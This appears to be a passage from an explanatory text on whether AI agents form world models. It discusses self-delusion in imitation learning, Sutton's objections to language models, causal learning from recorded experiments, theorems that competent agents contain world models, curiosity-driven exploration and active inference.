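Many recordings contain actions, such as those of a driver or a chess player, but they can still mislead a model if the person acted on information that the recording leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A model that learns from them will predict that whichever box someone opens will contain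 the prize, which is always true for the expert.

Now let the model play. It has no information about the boxes, so it picks one at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. If θ is the location of the prize, a the chosen box and o its contents, the two calculations are

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) P(θ)

where the sums run over both locations. The first line uses the choice of box as evidence about where the prize is, which makes sense only if the chooser knew. The second leaves each location with a probability of one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. Reducing the prediction loss can't correct it, because the model already predicts the recordings as well as possible.

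Their next example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. A somewhat careless expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model of this expert has to play 20 rounds without knowing which machine is best.

Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies the odds of machine 3 being the best, compared with any one of the others, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The loss divides the odds by 3, so overall they double even though the model lost. If it treats the choice as an intervention, only the loss counts, and the odds fall to a third. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of each version. Two of the self-deluding runs settled on a wrong machine, while all three corrected runs ended up playing mostly the best one.

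A language model is in a similar position when it continues text that it wrote itself. The people who wrote its training text often knew things they had not yet written down. If the model guesses someone's date of birth, it may treat the guess as something the writer knew and base the rest of its answer on it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation contains enough information to determine the answer. They also warn that training new models on the output of old ones can reinforce the old ones' delusions.

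Their remedy requires an expert to be present during training. The model predicts the expert's action but then takes its own. The expert reveals what they would have done in that situation, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. Fixed recordings cannot supply this correction because they do not show what the same expert would have done after the model's mistake. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

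### Sutton's objection to imitation

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects to imitation more broadly. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Dwarkesh Patel suggested that predicting trillions of tokens of text must require a world model. Sutton replied that language models imitate people, who have world models. In his view, this lets the language models predict what people will say, but not what will happen in the world.

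Sutton's main reason is that a real prediction can turn out wrong and change the predictor. An animal acts, observes the result and adjusts, but a language model's parameters stay the same during use, whatever the user replies. He also thinks intelligence requires a goal, and does not count next-token prediction as one because it has no effect on the world.

Patel answered that models do change course when a line of reasoning fails, and that reinforcement learning gives them goals such as solving a mathematics problem. Sutton considers mathematics a special case because it involves working out the consequences of known rules, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He accepted that one could start with a language model and add learning from experience, but said that methods that learn from experience and use more computing had always eventually outperformed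 methods built on human knowledge.

In a later Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that an agent must continually update its approximations because the world is so much more complex than the agent.

Sutton's claim that imitation produces no model of the world is too strong, since Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves and still formed an internal representation of the board. Text also reports what happened, as well as what people said about it. His argument about learning after training is stronger, but a model can respond to surprises without changing its parameters. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra tried actions, saw the results and wrote notes on the rules. It is less clear whether notes can replace lasting changes to the parameters over months of work.

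### Experiments in recorded data

The data a model learns from passively can include records of interventions. A scientific paper describes interventions and their results, and so does a forum thread about fixing a broken program. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a model could learn from such records how to run its own experiments.

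The researchers created random systems of five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed the effects. It then received a target variable and chose the intervention that would raise that variable the most. A transformer learned to imitate recordings of this expert. The researchers left every system in which D affected E, even indirectly, out of the training data, then tested the transformer on systems in which D had the strongest effect on E.

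The transformer ran its own experiments on the new systems and earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the transformer learned to test each of those five once and leave the rest alone. It did so even for combinations of relevant variables that had not appeared in training.

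The researchers also gave a text version of a related task to Chinchilla, which had only been pretrained. The model had to find out whether color, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three properties were the right answer. Chinchilla could still identify the third property, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

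These results seem to conflict with those of Ortega and colleagues because the two experts differ. In Ortega's example with the boxes, the expert acted on knowledge hidden from the imitator. Lampinen's expert first ran experiments that did not depend on how the variables were connected, then acted on results that the imitator, a transformer, could also see. Its actions were therefore not misleading evidence when the transformer produced them itself.

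The causal explanations also have different losses when the data include records of experiments. If X causes Y, and the record states that someone set X, the correct model has an average loss of 0.325 nats when it predicts Y, while a model in which Y causes X has a loss of 0.693 nats. But if only one record in 1,000 describes an experiment, the reversed model's average loss over all records is only 0.0004 nats higher. Prediction loss can select the correct causal model in this case, but the experiments that distinguish the two models have very little effect on the average.

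Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive learning is as good as acting. Their systems were small and had no feedback loops, and the expert's data were unusually clean. The transformer also had to intervene on a new system during the test, because observing it was not enough.

### Competence across many goals

If interventions reveal more than observations, an agent's success at achieving goals should tell us something about its world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*, showing that an agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

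The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its transition probabilities do not change, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, has at least two actions and always makes the same choice in the same situation.

A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent is competent up to depth n if, for every goal of depth at most n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 90% as often as an ideal agent.

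The proof gives a procedure for reading a probability from the agent's choices. Suppose pushing a door opens it with an unknown probability p, and the door closes again afterwards. The procedure works as follows:

1. Offer the agent a choice between two goals. It can press a left button and then push the door 20 times, with at most k openings, or press a right button and push it 20 times, with more than k openings.
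2. Record only which button it presses, since this shows which goal the agent is pursuing.
3. Start with k = 0 and raise it until the agent switches from right to left.
4. Estimate p as (k − 0.5)/20.

If p is 0.35, the probability of at most six openings is 0.42, and the probability of at most seven is 0.60. An ideal agent therefore switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 0.325. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at any k from 6 to 8, which gives an estimate between 0.275 and 0.375. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a complete world model without looking inside the agent.

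The error in each estimated probability P̂ is at most

| P̂ − P | ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. For P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.06 at a depth of 101 and 0.006 at a depth of 10,001. An agent guaranteed only a tenth of the best success rate (δ = 0.9) has a limit of 0.18 at depth 101, and reaches 0.06 at depth 901. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

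Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the limit for δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101 is 0.0047, almost five times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard and still miss a rare transition entirely.

An agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that are settled by its next step, no limits on the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed. For example, if every action has the same effect, any choice is optimal, whether the chance of success is 1% or 99%.

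To test the procedure, the researchers generated random environments with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behavior and then inferred each agent's world model from its choices. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities:

| Steps of experience | Error with goal depth set to 10 | Error with goal depth set to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 |
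| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. Going beyond a depth of 100 hardly helped. These agents planned with an explicit world model from the start, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a model from behavior, but not that an agent trained without one would develop one.

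The proof also uses unusual goals. Choosing between "at most seven openings" and "more than seven" comes close to stating the probability, which few practical tasks require, so an agent could be very useful without being competent at such goals. The theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, and Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses it to plan.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that simpler goals are enough. The agent can choose between the door opening on a single push and the door staying shut for s pushes in a row. If p is 0.25, an ideal agent prefers s = 4 (probability 0.316) to the single opening, but prefers the single opening to s = 5 (probability 0.237). These two choices place p between about 0.245 and 0.276. With goals of this kind, the error falls in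 proportion to log n/n, faster than in the original bound.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot see the full state. The second extension is limited because the goals still refer to the hidden states, so an agent might achieve a goal without being able to tell. If goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

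Competence on a narrower set of goals reveals less about an agent's world model. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent is not competent across the whole set, one can construct a different world in which the same behavior would count as competent, so behavior alone cannot show which world the agent's choices fit. The paper identifies bottlenecks and rare transitions as the main difficulty. The need for a wide set of goals matches the result for value equivalence, where adding policies and functions narrowed the set of acceptable models.

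### Competence when the environment changes

An agent that can handle many goals in one environment may still fail when that environment changes. Richens and Everitt had examined this case a year earlier. In their setting, an agent makes decisions that do not affect the environment, such as diagnoses. Someone intervenes on the environment, for instance by fixing a variable or adding noise to it, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent then has to make a good decision without further training.

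They prove that an agent with low regret under all such changes must have learned a causal model of everything that affects its reward. For example, suppose a bet costs 0.7 and pays 1 if Y is 1. After someone sets X to 1, the bet is worth 0.9 if X causes Y and 0.5 otherwise, so the agent should bet only if X causes Y. An agent that always bets correctly after interventions must therefore distinguish explanations that have the same prediction loss.

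In their general proof, Richens and Everitt mix interventions in different proportions and find the mixtures at which the agent's decision switches. From these mixtures they recover the direction and probabilities of each causal link. The recovered model is exact for an optimal agent, except in a few finely balanced environments. When regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret. They tested the recovery method on 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables.

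Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a drug. To assess these patients without retraining, the doctor has to know how the drug affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms, because correlations from the old ward would not be enough.

Adapting to changed environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose two variables, X and Y, change in the same time step. A table of transition probabilities can be enough to plan for any goal, even if it doesn't show which variable affects the other. The agent needs to know this only once someone interferes with one of them. An evaluation that varied only the goals could therefore select a model with the wrong causal structure.

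Both theorems set demanding conditions. The earlier one requires competence under interventions on every relevant variable, and no real test could include all of those interventions. Both also assume that the agent is already competent, so they do not cover how it should gather the experience it needs.

### Curiosity

An agent that chooses its own actions also chooses its own data. If it tries only to reduce its prediction loss, it has a reason to stay where everything is predictable. Researchers have therefore tried the opposite, rewarding the agent for reaching situations that its world model predicts badly:

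rₜ = ‖ ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁ ‖²

Here ŝₜ₊₁ is the predicted next state and sₜ₊₁ the actual one. This reward pushes the agent toward unfamiliar places, but also toward noise. If each pixel of a television picture is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error stays at 0.25 per pixel. The agent can therefore keep collecting this reward indefinitely by watching static.

Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2018 by placing a television in a simulated maze and giving a curious agent an action that changed the channel at random. With the television there, the agent learned to reach the goal far more slowly.

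In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead of the errors themselves. If L is the prediction loss on the same experience before and after an update to the model, the reward is

rₜ = L(θ_old) − L(θ_new)

Suppose an agent can walk down a familiar corridor, watch static or work a strange door handle. After an update, its prediction error is still 0.01 for the corridor and 0.25 for the static, but has fallen from 0.16 to 0.10 for the handle. Rewarding error would send the agent to the static. Rewarding learning progress, measured as the drop in error, gives it 0.06 for the handle and nothing for the other two. Once the agent can predict the handle, that reward also disappears, and the agent moves on.

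Kuno Kim and colleagues tested a version of this in 2020, using a running average of the model's past parameters as θ_old. Their agent, in a simulated three-dimensional world, chose which of several moving objects to watch, and some of the objects moved unpredictably. The agent focused on movements that were complex but learnable, and its world model became more accurate than those of agents with several other forms of curiosity.

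Learning progress also gives an agent a reason to experiment. Once the agent has learned how often X and Y occur together, further observation brings no progress. But if its model has the direction of causation backwards, setting X and predicting Y can eventually reduce its loss from 0.693 to 0.325 nats per trial.

However, the method can make an agent give up too early. An agent rewarded for progress on held-out problems would probably have abandoned division modulo 97 long before the general rule emerged.

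### Active inference

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, combines curiosity and goals in one quantity. An agent's preferences take the form of a probability distribution p(o), which gives high probability to observations the agent wants. The agent chooses the plan π with the lowest expected free energy:

G(π) = −E[ D_KL( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) ) ] − E[ ln p(o) ]

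The averages run over the observations o that the agent expects if it follows the plan. The divergence D_KL measures how much an observation would change the agent's beliefs q about the hidden state s, so the first term favors informative plans. The second term favors plans that lead to preferred observations. Looking inside one of Ortega's two boxes would reveal where the prize is and so provide ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information. Static that reveals nothing about the hidden state provides zero, however unpredictable it is.

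A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* used active inference to answer Sutton, arguing that a system could learn abstractions and a generative world model without a reward, by only minimizing prediction error. This might work if someone else supplies the data, but an agent that picks its own data could minimize its errors by sitting in a dark room, a well-known objection to active inference. The theory avoids this through preferences over observations, encoded in p(o), and ln p(o) functions much like a reward.

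In 2025 researchers at the company VERSES presented AXIOM, an agent that plans with expected free energy. It learned each of a set of simple video games within 10,000 steps, without using gradient descent. AXIOM also had built-in assumptions about objects and their interactions that suited these games, so its fast learning is only weak evidence for expected free energy.

Active inference assumes that agents have world models. Richens and colleagues see their theorem as support for this assumption, because it derives a world model from competence, which researchers can measure. But the theorem applies equally to agents that maximize an ordinary reward, so it gives no reason to prefer expected free energy over reward.
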